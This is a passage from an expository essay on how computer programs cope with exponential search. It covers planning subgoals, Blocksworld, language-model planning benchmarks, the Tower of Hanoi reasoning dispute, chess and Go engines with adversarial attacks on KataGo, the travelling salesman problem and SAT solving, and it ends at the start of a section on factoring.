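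In 1987, Korf called subgoals serializable if a planner can achieve them in some order without ever undoing one it has already achieved. The subgoals of placing the Cube's pieces one at a time are not serializable when the actions are ordinary turns, because the solver has to move pieces that are already in place. They become serializable when the planner counts each macro as one action. Thistlethwaite's subgoals are serializable even when each action is a single turn.

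Much smaller puzzles can also have subgoals that interfere with each other. *Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three blocks. Block C stands on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If a planner starts by putting B on C, A is underneath both, and the planner has to take the tower apart to reach it. If it starts by putting A on B, it cannot then move B onto C without disturbing A. The solution is to put C on the table first, a subgoal that is not part of the stated goal.

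Yu and colleagues built a planner that looks for such conflicts and inserts intermediate states to remove them. If an ordinary planner is still too slow on the resulting subproblems, a language model proposes more intermediate states. The researchers report that this worked better than having the model recommend individual actions. That fits the lock example, where dividing the search reduced it far more than pruning did.

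### When a coarse plan helps

A program can also find its own stages by first solving a simplified version of the task. In 1974, Earl Sacerdoti described ABSTRIPS, a planner that ranked the conditions for each action by importance. It made a rough plan that met only the most important conditions, then added steps to meet the rest. Travellers do much the same when they choose a flight before working out how to get to the airport. Around 1990, Craig Knoblock wrote a program that worked out suitable levels of detail from the description of the task.

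Under good conditions, dividing a problem into stages can turn exponential growth in the search into linear growth. Suppose a plan needs n steps with b options at each, so that a direct search has to consider up to b^n sequences. If a coarse plan supplies a waypoint every k steps, the planner has n/k gaps to fill, with up to b^k sequences to consider for each. It still has to find the waypoints, but that is a shorter planning problem of n/k steps, which an even coarser plan can divide in the same way. All the levels together contain about n/(k − 1) gaps, so the total is about b^k × n/(k − 1) sequences. As long as k stays fixed, doubling the length of the plan only doubles the work. For a plan of 625 steps with ten options each and a waypoint every five steps, there are 156 gaps to fill across all levels, or about 16 million sequences instead of 10^625.

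This calculation assumes that there are enough levels and that the coarse levels have no more options per step than the detailed one. It also assumes that the planner can work out every coarse plan in detail. Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang called this the downward refinement property. Bylander notes that they gave efficient tests for it.

Without that property, the savings can disappear. Ignoring some conditions never rules out a workable plan, but it allows plans that cannot work, such as a journey whose last flight lands after the last train has left. Suppose that each step of a coarse plan has an even chance of working out in detail, and that any failure forces the planner to start again with a new coarse plan. The planner will need 16 attempts on average with four coarse steps and about a million with 20, so the work again grows exponentially, now with the number of coarse steps. If no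 coarse plan works, the planner must fall back on the direct search, and the time spent on coarse plans is wasted.

For this reason, Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is awkward to divide into stages. The player can only push boxes, not pull them, so the obvious coarse plan of giving each box a destination and delivering them one by one can fail. A box delivered too early can block the others, and one pushed into the wrong corner stays there for the rest of the game.

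### Blocksworld: any plan or the shortest plan

Blocksworld, the puzzle of rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time, was a favourite test of early AI. It is easy if any plan will do. The solver puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks from the bottom up, which always works and moves no block more than twice. Bylander uses a slightly modified Blocksworld as an example of a class of planning tasks that a program can solve in polynomial time, because the program can aim for one known intermediate state in which all the blocks are unstacked.

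Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard, as Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau, and independently Stephen Chenoweth, proved. The difficulty comes from deadlocks, in which no block in a group can reach its final position until another block in the group has moved. Suppose A stands on B and C stands on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. A cannot move onto D until C has left it, and C cannot move onto B until A has left it, so one of the two needs an extra move to the table. In a large task, one well-chosen extra move may break several deadlocks, and choosing the smallest set of these moves is a combinatorial problem.

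The gap between the two versions is modest if the solver can accept a longer plan. Blocks that already sit correctly on a correct stack can stay there. Every other block has to move at least once in any plan, and the simple method moves it at most twice, so the plan is never more than twice the minimum length. As with the Cube, the exponential computation comes mainly from requiring the shortest solution.

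### Language models as planners

Planners such as LAMA, a standard program from 2010, find some of their own subgoals. LAMA looks for landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan, and uses them to guide its search. It derives these landmarks from the formal description of each new task, which partly answers Lighthill's charge that the knowledge in heuristic programs always comes from people.

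Large language models were a poor alternative for years. Several influential papers from 2023 and 2024 argued that the models could not plan and only imitated the look of plans in their training text. The tests behind this claim were small. In PlanBench, a common collection, the Blocksworld tasks had at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps, and early models still failed most of them.

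That claim is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight planning domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some had plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models received a formal description of each task, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. They had one attempt and could not use other software, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

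Corrêa and colleagues also ran every task with its names replaced by random strings. This doesn't affect a classical planner, but it removes the hints that words like "truck" and "drive" give a language model.

| Planner or model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
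| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small for a single run, and the results vary widely between domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, against 23 for Scorpion Maidu. But it solved fewer tasks than Scorpion Maidu in coordinating planetary rovers (16 against 31) and in Sokoban (15 against 22). Gemini seems to do best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times.

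Memory of similar puzzles explains part of the result. Even with scrambled names, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the underlying puzzle in its written reasoning in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. But in the other four, which it never identified, scrambling reduced the number of tasks it solved by only seven in total. In Blocksworld, its reasoning often followed the method of putting everything on the table first. A model that recalls this method doesn't need to search for it, so some of the credit belongs to the many earlier solvers whose work is in the training data.

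The models also use far more computation. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory, whereas the classical planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes and typically finished within seconds. These results all concern finding a valid plan of any length. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding a shortest one.

### Tower of Hanoi and the "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

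In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and 20 take over a million. A player who knows the method still has to make all these moves, but never has to search for them. On every other move, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

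The Tower of Hanoi was at the centre of a dispute in 2025 about models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested several of these models on four puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Including the solution method in the instructions did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

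Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests had confused the ability to reason with the ability to type out a solution. He found that several models could easily write a short program that solved the puzzle with 15 disks, though he had run only a few trials. He also pointed out that the models had lost marks for failing impossible versions of another puzzle, River Crossing. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people.

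In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases but defended the rest. They argued that limits on answer length could not explain the failures in the Tower of Hanoi because the first wrong move came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Lawsen himself had calculated that solutions for 12 or 13 disks would fit within the limits. He suggested that the models stopped before reaching them, which may explain unfinished answers but not illegal moves.

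Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both positions with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that answer length was no longer an obstacle, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. On River Crossing, once they had removed the impossible cases, it solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Its worst results came with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. So Shojaee and colleagues were right that the Tower of Hanoi failures had a cause other than answer length, and Lawsen was right about River Crossing.

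Neither puzzle has a large search space at the sizes where the models failed. Eight disks have 3^8 = 6,561 legal arrangements. Three pairs and a boat have at most 2^7 = 128, and the models in the Apple tests often failed there too. An ordinary program can quickly search either space exhaustively. The failures were evidence about how reliably those models followed rules over many steps, but were little evidence about whether a solver can avoid combinatorial explosion. The planning tasks of Corrêa and colleagues test that better, because many of them have enormous search spaces and no fixed rule for the next move.

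Even a low error rate can make a long solution almost certain to fail. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver that gets one step in a thousand wrong has a 77 per cent chance of completing the 255 moves for eight disks, but effectively no chance of completing the 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Every call received the solution method and the current position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and made a move only when it was three votes ahead of any alternative. If errors are independent, this voting reduces an error rate of one in a thousand to about one in a billion. The system completed all the moves for 20 disks without a mistake.

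People had supplied the method and divided the problem into steps, so this was a success in execution alone. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) also found a weakness in voting, using a puzzle where two rows of checkers have to change places. The models were right nearly every time on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time, and adding votes on those moves makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé got past many of them by having the model continue for eight moves before the system chose one, since a wrong move often led to a visible contradiction later. With this method, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve the puzzle with 13 checkers on each side, where isolated steps had failed beyond 11. The difficult moves were largely different for each model, which suggests that the difficulty came from the models rather than the puzzle.

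## Chess and Go: trained judgement in place of calculation

Unlike the planning puzzles, where nothing changes until the solver acts, chess and Go have an opponent who chooses every second move, so a plan must include an answer to each possible reply.

Chess has about 10^47 positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. Roughly one in a hundred of these is legal. The number of possible games is larger, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. With about 250 moves available per turn and 150 turns, Go has about 10^360 possible games, compared with 10^123 for chess.

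### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

In principle, a program could play either game perfectly with a method called minimax. It would follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, label each ending as a win, draw or loss, and work backwards to value earlier positions, assuming that each player always chooses the move that is best for them. Real programs cannot search that far, so they stop after some number of moves and estimate who is ahead. Older chess programs made this estimate by counting pieces and scoring features such as the safety of the king.

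Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax with less work. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves it a pawn up at worst. It then looks at move B and finds that the first reply it examines wins a knight for nothing for the opponent. The program can skip the other replies to B, because none of them can make B better than A.

A program has to examine every reply to show that a move is good, but only one strong reply to show that it is bad. If the program always tries the best move first, it needs to examine only every other level of the tree in full, which cuts b^d to about b^(d/2). In chess, looking eight moves ahead means about 2.3 trillion final positions without pruning and about three million with perfect pruning. The same computer can therefore look about twice as far ahead. For a whole game, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar calculate that perfect pruning would still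 leave 10^61 sequences. No program achieves perfect pruning, because it would have to know the best move in every position before searching.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran this kind of search on special-purpose chips and examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. People chose and tuned the features it used to judge positions, so Lighthill's complaint that the knowledge in such programs comes from human experts still applied.

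### Policy, value and Monte Carlo tree search

This approach failed in Go. A typical position offers about seven times as many moves as in chess, and according to *Learning to Play*, no scientist could find heuristics that worked. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned its heuristics instead, using two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, which reduces the branching factor b. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, which reduces the depth d. Looking ten moves ahead in Go means examining about 10^24 sequences if every move is included, but only about a million with four candidates per turn.

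Both estimates guide a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which examines promising lines much more deeply than others. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it works in AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, which merged the two networks into one. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree of possible games. At every step, it picks the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average value of the positions already searched beyond that move. The other is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the policy gives a higher probability and shrinks with each visit. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. After many simulations, typically 1,600 in training, the program favours the moves it has visited most.

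The policy can be wrong, and the search can override it. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it played a move that professionals would hardly ever consider. Its policy network, trained on human games, estimated the chance that a person would play it at about one in ten thousand. The search selected the move anyway, and AlphaGo won the game.

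AlphaGo Zero used no human games and began with completely random play (DeepMind, 2017). The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict who won. The improved network then makes the next round of searches stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

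If AlphaGo Zero's training games averaged 200 moves, they took about 1.6 trillion simulations. Deep Blue could examine that many positions in a few hours, but it learned nothing from them for its next game. The training covered a negligible fraction of Go's positions, so the network could not have memorized the answers.

In 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Their program, AlphaZero, played 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading program of the same type as Deep Blue. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

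| Program | Chess positions examined per second | Source of its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | 100–200 million | Human experts |
| Stockfish (2016 version) | 60 million | Human experts |
| AlphaZero (2018) | 60,000 | Nine hours of games against itself |

An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), gives 80,000 positions a second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish, so the ratio is roughly a thousand in both versions. AlphaZero still won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The difference in total computation was smaller than the difference in positions searched per second, because AlphaZero ran a large neural network for every position and had four specialized AI chips as well as the 44 processor cores that Stockfish used. Its nine hours of training also used about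 5,000 such chips.

### How much search judgement replaces

Researchers can measure how much judgement contributes to a program's strength by switching off its search. They usually report strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of the time. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 with none. If the scale holds over so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But the network alone was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that used a large search to beat the European champion in 2015.

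Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took ten million human games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish to score every legal move in every position. They then trained a network to predict those scores. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the best. In blitz, a fast form of chess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess.

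Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do, though they also note that the two groups of opponents are hard to compare. The network also had a little help from Stockfish, which chose among its five best moves when all of them looked over 99 per cent certain to win, because the network tended to drift between winning plans without finishing the game.

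They also rated two programs that learned through self-play, with and without search:

| Chess program | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

So even a small search adds over 400 points to the better of the two estimates. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source successor to AlphaZero, and its value network without search comes close to AlphaZero with search.

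These networks can recognise some things that would otherwise take a very long lookahead to find. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, shows a network finding the only move that reaches a fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely. The network also finds a famous long march by Nigel Short's king. However, a network may do something like search internally, and more layers allow more successive steps of calculation. Ruoss and colleagues found that, among networks with the same number of parameters, one with 16 layers solved 81 per cent of their test puzzles and one with two layers solved 55 per cent.

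Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search during play. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much computation during play. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But the training is done only once and serves all later games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar links between computation and strength in Connect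 Four and Pentago.

### Search moved into training

Judging by these measurements, much of the search seems to have moved into training. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the results of its own searches. The network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from moves scored by Stockfish's searches, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days, or about 24 years. During a game, either network can use what it learned in a fraction of a second. Klein's fire lieutenant relied on past experience in much the same way.

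AlphaGo Zero also provides an example that McCarthy lacked when he replied to Lighthill. It is a program that acquired its own heuristics, and it did so for Go, where people had failed to write them down. People still supplied the rules and chose the type of network. That type suits Go because a local pattern means much the same anywhere on the board, but it also worked in chess, where the fit is poorer.

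The best-known reading of this history is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Using chess and Go as examples, he argued that general methods that benefit from more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

That seems right about the direction of progress in these games, but human knowledge can still greatly reduce the computation needed for training. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns by AlphaZero's method with many refinements, including an input that marks stones at risk from a common kind of capture. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, write that these changes made training several orders of magnitude more efficient than in earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo.

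Learning does not remove exponential growth either. Jones found that the computation needed to learn perfect play in Hex rose sevenfold each time the side of the board grew by one cell. Exhaustive search grows much faster, since enlarging an eight-by-eight board to nine-by-nine adds 17 cells and multiplies the possible arrangements by up to 3^17, or about 129 million. But if the sevenfold rise continued, a 19-by-19 board would still need about 280 million times as much training computation as a nine-by-nine one.

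Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength that might mark a key insight, and found none. I think this is weak evidence against such insights, because a program's strength can rise smoothly even as it makes separate discoveries. AlphaGo Zero's strength also rose smoothly, yet it learned particular corner sequences at identifiable times, and learned "ladders", one of the first tactics that human beginners learn, surprisingly late.

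The two traditions, calculation and trained judgement, have largely merged. By 2024, Stockfish also evaluated positions with a neural network, one small and fast enough to let it keep searching huge numbers of positions. Researchers have since applied AlphaZero's combination of learning and search to mathematical proof.

### Strong play without a solution

A game is solved when someone has proved what happens if both sides play perfectly. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions, is a draw. They searched forward from the start of the game until they reached positions with ten pieces or fewer, and tables gave the exact result of every such position.

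Nobody has solved chess or full-size Go. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, but they have no proof. Jones could confirm that his best Hex networks matched perfect play only because another program, MoHex, already played perfectly on boards of that size.

Theoretical results make a general shortcut for Go unlikely. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) shows that when the board can be any size and the record of earlier positions is supplied in compressed form, deciding who wins is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. This result concerns the worst case, and the proof uses contrived positions with long cycles of captures.

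The difference between strong and perfect play also matters in practice. Wang and colleagues trained programs purely to beat KataGo, and their best one won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that KataGo is already superhuman at about 64 positions per move. The program that beat it took about 14 per cent as much computation to train as KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs.

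The attack leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

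More search helped KataGo, but only gradually. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. This is probably because the search uses the same network to choose which moves to explore and to judge the resulting positions, so extra simulations often repeat the network's mistake.

KataGo's developers began adding examples of the attack to its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon became almost harmless, but with further training it won 47 per cent of games against a newer KataGo. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences against freshly trained attackers:

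| Defence | Attacker's wins with KataGo-style search of 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a wide enough range of attacks might eventually work. Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so they suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. Human players can easily learn to avoid the trap.

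### Move 37 or an endgame table

In chess endgames, exhaustive search can find what judgement misses. To build an endgame table, a program starts from every possible checkmate and works backwards, one move at a time, until it has recorded the exact result of every position with a given set of pieces. Tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, about 420 trillion in total. Each additional piece makes the task roughly a hundred times larger.

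Some of the forced wins in these tables take more than 500 moves. Many would end as draws under tournament rules, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Nobody has explained the longest wins with the ideas that players use elsewhere, such as forks and pins. We know these moves win only because the program checked every alternative.

People who debate how much a superintelligent AI could achieve use move 37 and the endgame tables as opposite models of good solutions in fields such as biology. If these solutions resemble move 37, a system with better judgement will find them, and experts may understand them afterwards. If they resemble the 500-move wins in the tables, only exhaustive search will find them, and greater intelligence helps little. Exhaustive search is possible for chess positions with seven pieces, but a virus or a molecular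 machine has too many possible designs to search them all.

Pessimists argue that the longest wins in chess endings may have no explanation shorter than the calculation itself, just as there may be no reason why the billionth digit of pi is what it is. Others reply that a compact explanation may exist but nobody has found it. Today's programs can play these endings from a table, but that does not mean they could write a good textbook about them.

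The mutilated chessboard supports the reply, since its proof is exponentially long in one set of terms and a few lines long in another. Pi is also a weaker example than it looks. In 1995, Simon Plouffe found a formula that gives a distant binary digit of pi without calculating all the earlier ones. It still takes a lot of arithmetic and doesn't explain why the digit has that value, but few people had expected such a shortcut to exist.

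Another objection is that scientific discovery has never worked like an endgame table, since no one could have invented the microscope by trying every arrangement of matter. This objection, like the argument from engines and processors, applies only to inventions that people have managed to make.

Chess contains both kinds of solution, so the choice between them depends partly on how common each kind is and partly on what the solver needs. A chess program can beat every human without having worked out a single 500-move win, because it can usually steer the game towards positions it can evaluate well. Someone who needs a molecule with one exact property has less freedom to choose an easier problem.

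## Routes, logic problems and codes: hard in theory, sometimes easy in practice

Someone who needs the shortest delivery route or the factors of a particular number cannot switch to an easier problem, but the difficulty depends surprisingly little on the number of candidates. In 2025, a team found a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that none of the roughly 2 × 10^367,308 possible tours is shorter (University of Waterloo, *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*). Yet nobody knows how to factor a well-chosen 617-digit number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, although it has only about 10^308 possible divisors.

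### The travelling salesman

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has to visit n cities and return home by the shortest route. From a fixed starting city, he can visit the others in (n − 1)! orders, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 tours. That makes three tours for four cities, 181,440 for ten and about 2.6 × 10^19 for 22. Checking all the tours of 22 cities at a billion a second would take about 800 years. The University of Waterloo quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best one.

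The claim is true only of a program that checks tours one by one. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that groups partial routes that visit the same cities and end in the same one, then keeps only the shortest in each group. For n cities, it takes roughly n² × 2^n steps. For 22 cities that is about two billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. The number of steps still grows exponentially, and nobody has proved a much better guarantee for every possible table of distances.

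Solving much larger problems depends on proving that no tour can be shorter than a certain length. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes the method. The solver gives every link between two cities a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tour uses the link and 0 means it does not. It then minimises the total length under rules that every tour obeys. For example, the numbers on the links at each city must add up to two. Allowing fractions turns the problem into a looser version, called a linear relaxation, which the solver can solve quickly with linear programming, a standard method for minimising a sum under such rules. Every real tour is still permitted, so the minimum is never longer than the shortest tour.

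Suppose six cities form two groups of three, with 1 km between cities in the same group and 10 km between cities in different groups. If the numbers on the links at each city only have to add up to two, the shortest solution is two separate triangles totalling 6 km. A further rule requires the numbers on the links between the groups to add up to at least two, since a salesman who enters a group also has to leave it. This raises the minimum to 24 km. A tour of exactly that length exists, so it must be the shortest, and there is no need to compare all 60 tours.

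In larger problems, the shortest answer usually contains fractions, such as half of a link. The solver then looks for another rule that every tour obeys but the current answer breaks. This rule is called a cutting plane because, in geometric terms, it slices off the current answer and leaves all the tours. There are exponentially many of these rules too, but the solver needs only some of those that its current answers break.

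When further cuts bring little improvement, the solver picks a link and treats the tours with it and the tours without it as separate problems. If the minimum for either problem is longer than a tour the solver already has, it can discard every tour in that group. Solving the Korean problem required only 2,121 of these subproblems. The computation ran on many processors for three months and used about 44 years of processor time in total.

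The sizes in this table come from the University of Waterloo's list of solved problems:

| Year | Cities | Possible tours, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 49 | 10^60 |
| 1977 | 120 | 10^196 |
| 1987 | 2,392 | 10^7,041 |
| 1998 | 13,509 | 10^49,931 |
| 2004 | 24,978 | 10^98,992 |
| 2006 | 85,900 | 10^386,521 |

Faster hardware alone cannot explain this growth. A computer a trillion times as fast would extend an exhaustive search from 49 cities to only 56. The 85,900-point problem came from chip design at Bell Laboratories and is still the largest instance in the University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tours*. The Korean tour is the largest solved with road-map distances.

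Finding a very good tour is much easier than proving that it is the best. Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University uses a program that starts with a tour and repeatedly exchanges a few links for shorter ones. An hour after he received the Korean distances, he had a tour 0.09 per cent longer than the optimum. The next day he combined 47 such tours and found the optimum, though the team needed another two months to prove it. Nobody has yet proved that any tour of 1,904,711 places around the world is optimal, but the bounds in the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* show that the best known tour is at most 0.047 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

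The theoretical guarantees are far weaker. In 1976, Nicos Christofides found a fast method whose tours are never more than 50 per cent longer than the shortest possible, provided that no detour is shorter than the direct trip. Later work has lowered this limit only minutely. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within about 0.8 per cent of the shortest for every such table of distances. Helsgaun's program does better on real maps because they are not the worst case.

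However, nobody can reliably predict which maps will be easy. Four earlier road-map problems had fewer stops than the Korean one but needed between 113,651 and 830,505 subproblems. The team had changed its methods to make the search smaller, but the University of Waterloo acknowledges that the team may also have been lucky.

### Satisfiability: learning from contradictions

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause is a list of statements joined by "or", as in resolution. With n variables, there are 2^n possible settings. In 1971, Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete, so engineers can translate many other problems into it. They use SAT solvers to check computer chip designs, for example.

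The basic method for solving Boolean satisfiability problems dates from 1962. Dixon, Ginsberg and Parkes (2011), in *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I*, describe it as a search that also fills in forced values. The solver guesses a value for one variable, then looks for clauses that can now be made true in only one way. It fills in the values those clauses require, which may force others. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries the opposite guess. On difficult chip-checking problems, it spends most of its time filling in forced values.

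In the 1990s, researchers added clause learning, which stops a solver from repeating a mistake. Suppose a host is drawing up a guest list. If Ann and Bob both come, Carol must come, because she is driving them. But Carol refuses to come if both are there. The solver guesses that Ann comes, makes guesses about ten other people, and then guesses that Bob comes. This leads to a contradiction, because Carol must both come and stay away. A basic solver might change its guesses about the other ten and run into the same contradiction up to 1,024 times. A clause-learning solver traces the contradiction to Ann and Bob and adds the clause "not Ann or not Bob", so it never again guesses that both come.

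The new clause is a lemma that the program found without human help, and it follows from the old clauses by resolution. Dixon and colleagues explain that when a formula has no solution, the failed search amounts to a resolution proof, so ordinary solvers do badly on the mutilated chessboard and the pigeonhole principle, where every resolution proof is very long.

Even so, modern solvers often handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. But a random formula with several hundred variables can defeat them.

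### The critical ratio and backdoor variables

In 3-SAT, every clause has three variables, each of which may have a "not" in front. A clause rules out one eighth of all true/false assignments, so a random formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions on average. This average falls below one at about 5.19 clauses per variable. Most large random formulas already have no solution above about 4.27 clauses per variable, but a few with very many solutions pull the average up. The 4.27 figure comes from experiments and physicists' calculations, and nobody has fully proved it for 3-SAT.

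In the early 1990s, researchers found that the hardest random formulas lie close to this ratio. Formulas with far fewer clauses have so many solutions that a solver soon finds one. In formulas with far more, most guesses quickly lead to a contradiction. Near the critical ratio, a solver often makes many more guesses before detecting that an earlier one was wrong.

The difficulty is greatest when the formula has no solution. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that resolution proofs for such random formulas almost always grow exponentially, and clause learning can't avoid this. When a solution exists, survey propagation, a method from 2002, can often find one even with a million variables, at ratios only slightly below the critical one. It estimates which values each variable is likely to take and fixes the most certain variables first.

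One explanation for solvers' success on industrial formulas is that these formulas have small backdoors, an idea Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman introduced in 2003. A backdoor is a group of variables whose correct values make the rest of the formula easy to solve by a simple method, such as filling in forced values. In a delivery-planning formula with 6,783 variables, they found a backdoor of only 12. Those 12 variables have 4,096 possible settings, while the full formula has about 10^2,042. The other variables mostly record consequences, such as where each parcel is after each step.

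A solver still has to find the backdoor, and finding the smallest one is a hard problem. Researchers usually identify backdoors after solving the formula, so a small backdoor shows that a short search was possible but does not fully explain how the solver achieved it.

Another proposed explanation is that the variables in industrial formulas form clusters with few clauses linking them, like McCarthy's "weakly connected subproblems". Formulas with this structure are often solved quickly. However, Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia showed in 2016 that some formulas with strong clusters still take clause-learning solvers exponential time.

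Dixon and colleagues attribute most of the progress in this field to the use of hidden structure. They also point out that translating a problem into clauses can hide structure that richer languages express directly, such as the rule "at least five of these are true".

Some industrial-looking formulas remain very hard to solve. In *Reasons to believe* (2006), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the best SAT methods worked surprisingly well on some kinds of formula but failed on those derived from factoring. These formulas have plenty of structure, since they describe a multiplication, but SAT solvers can't use that structure.

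### Factoring: from trial division to sieves

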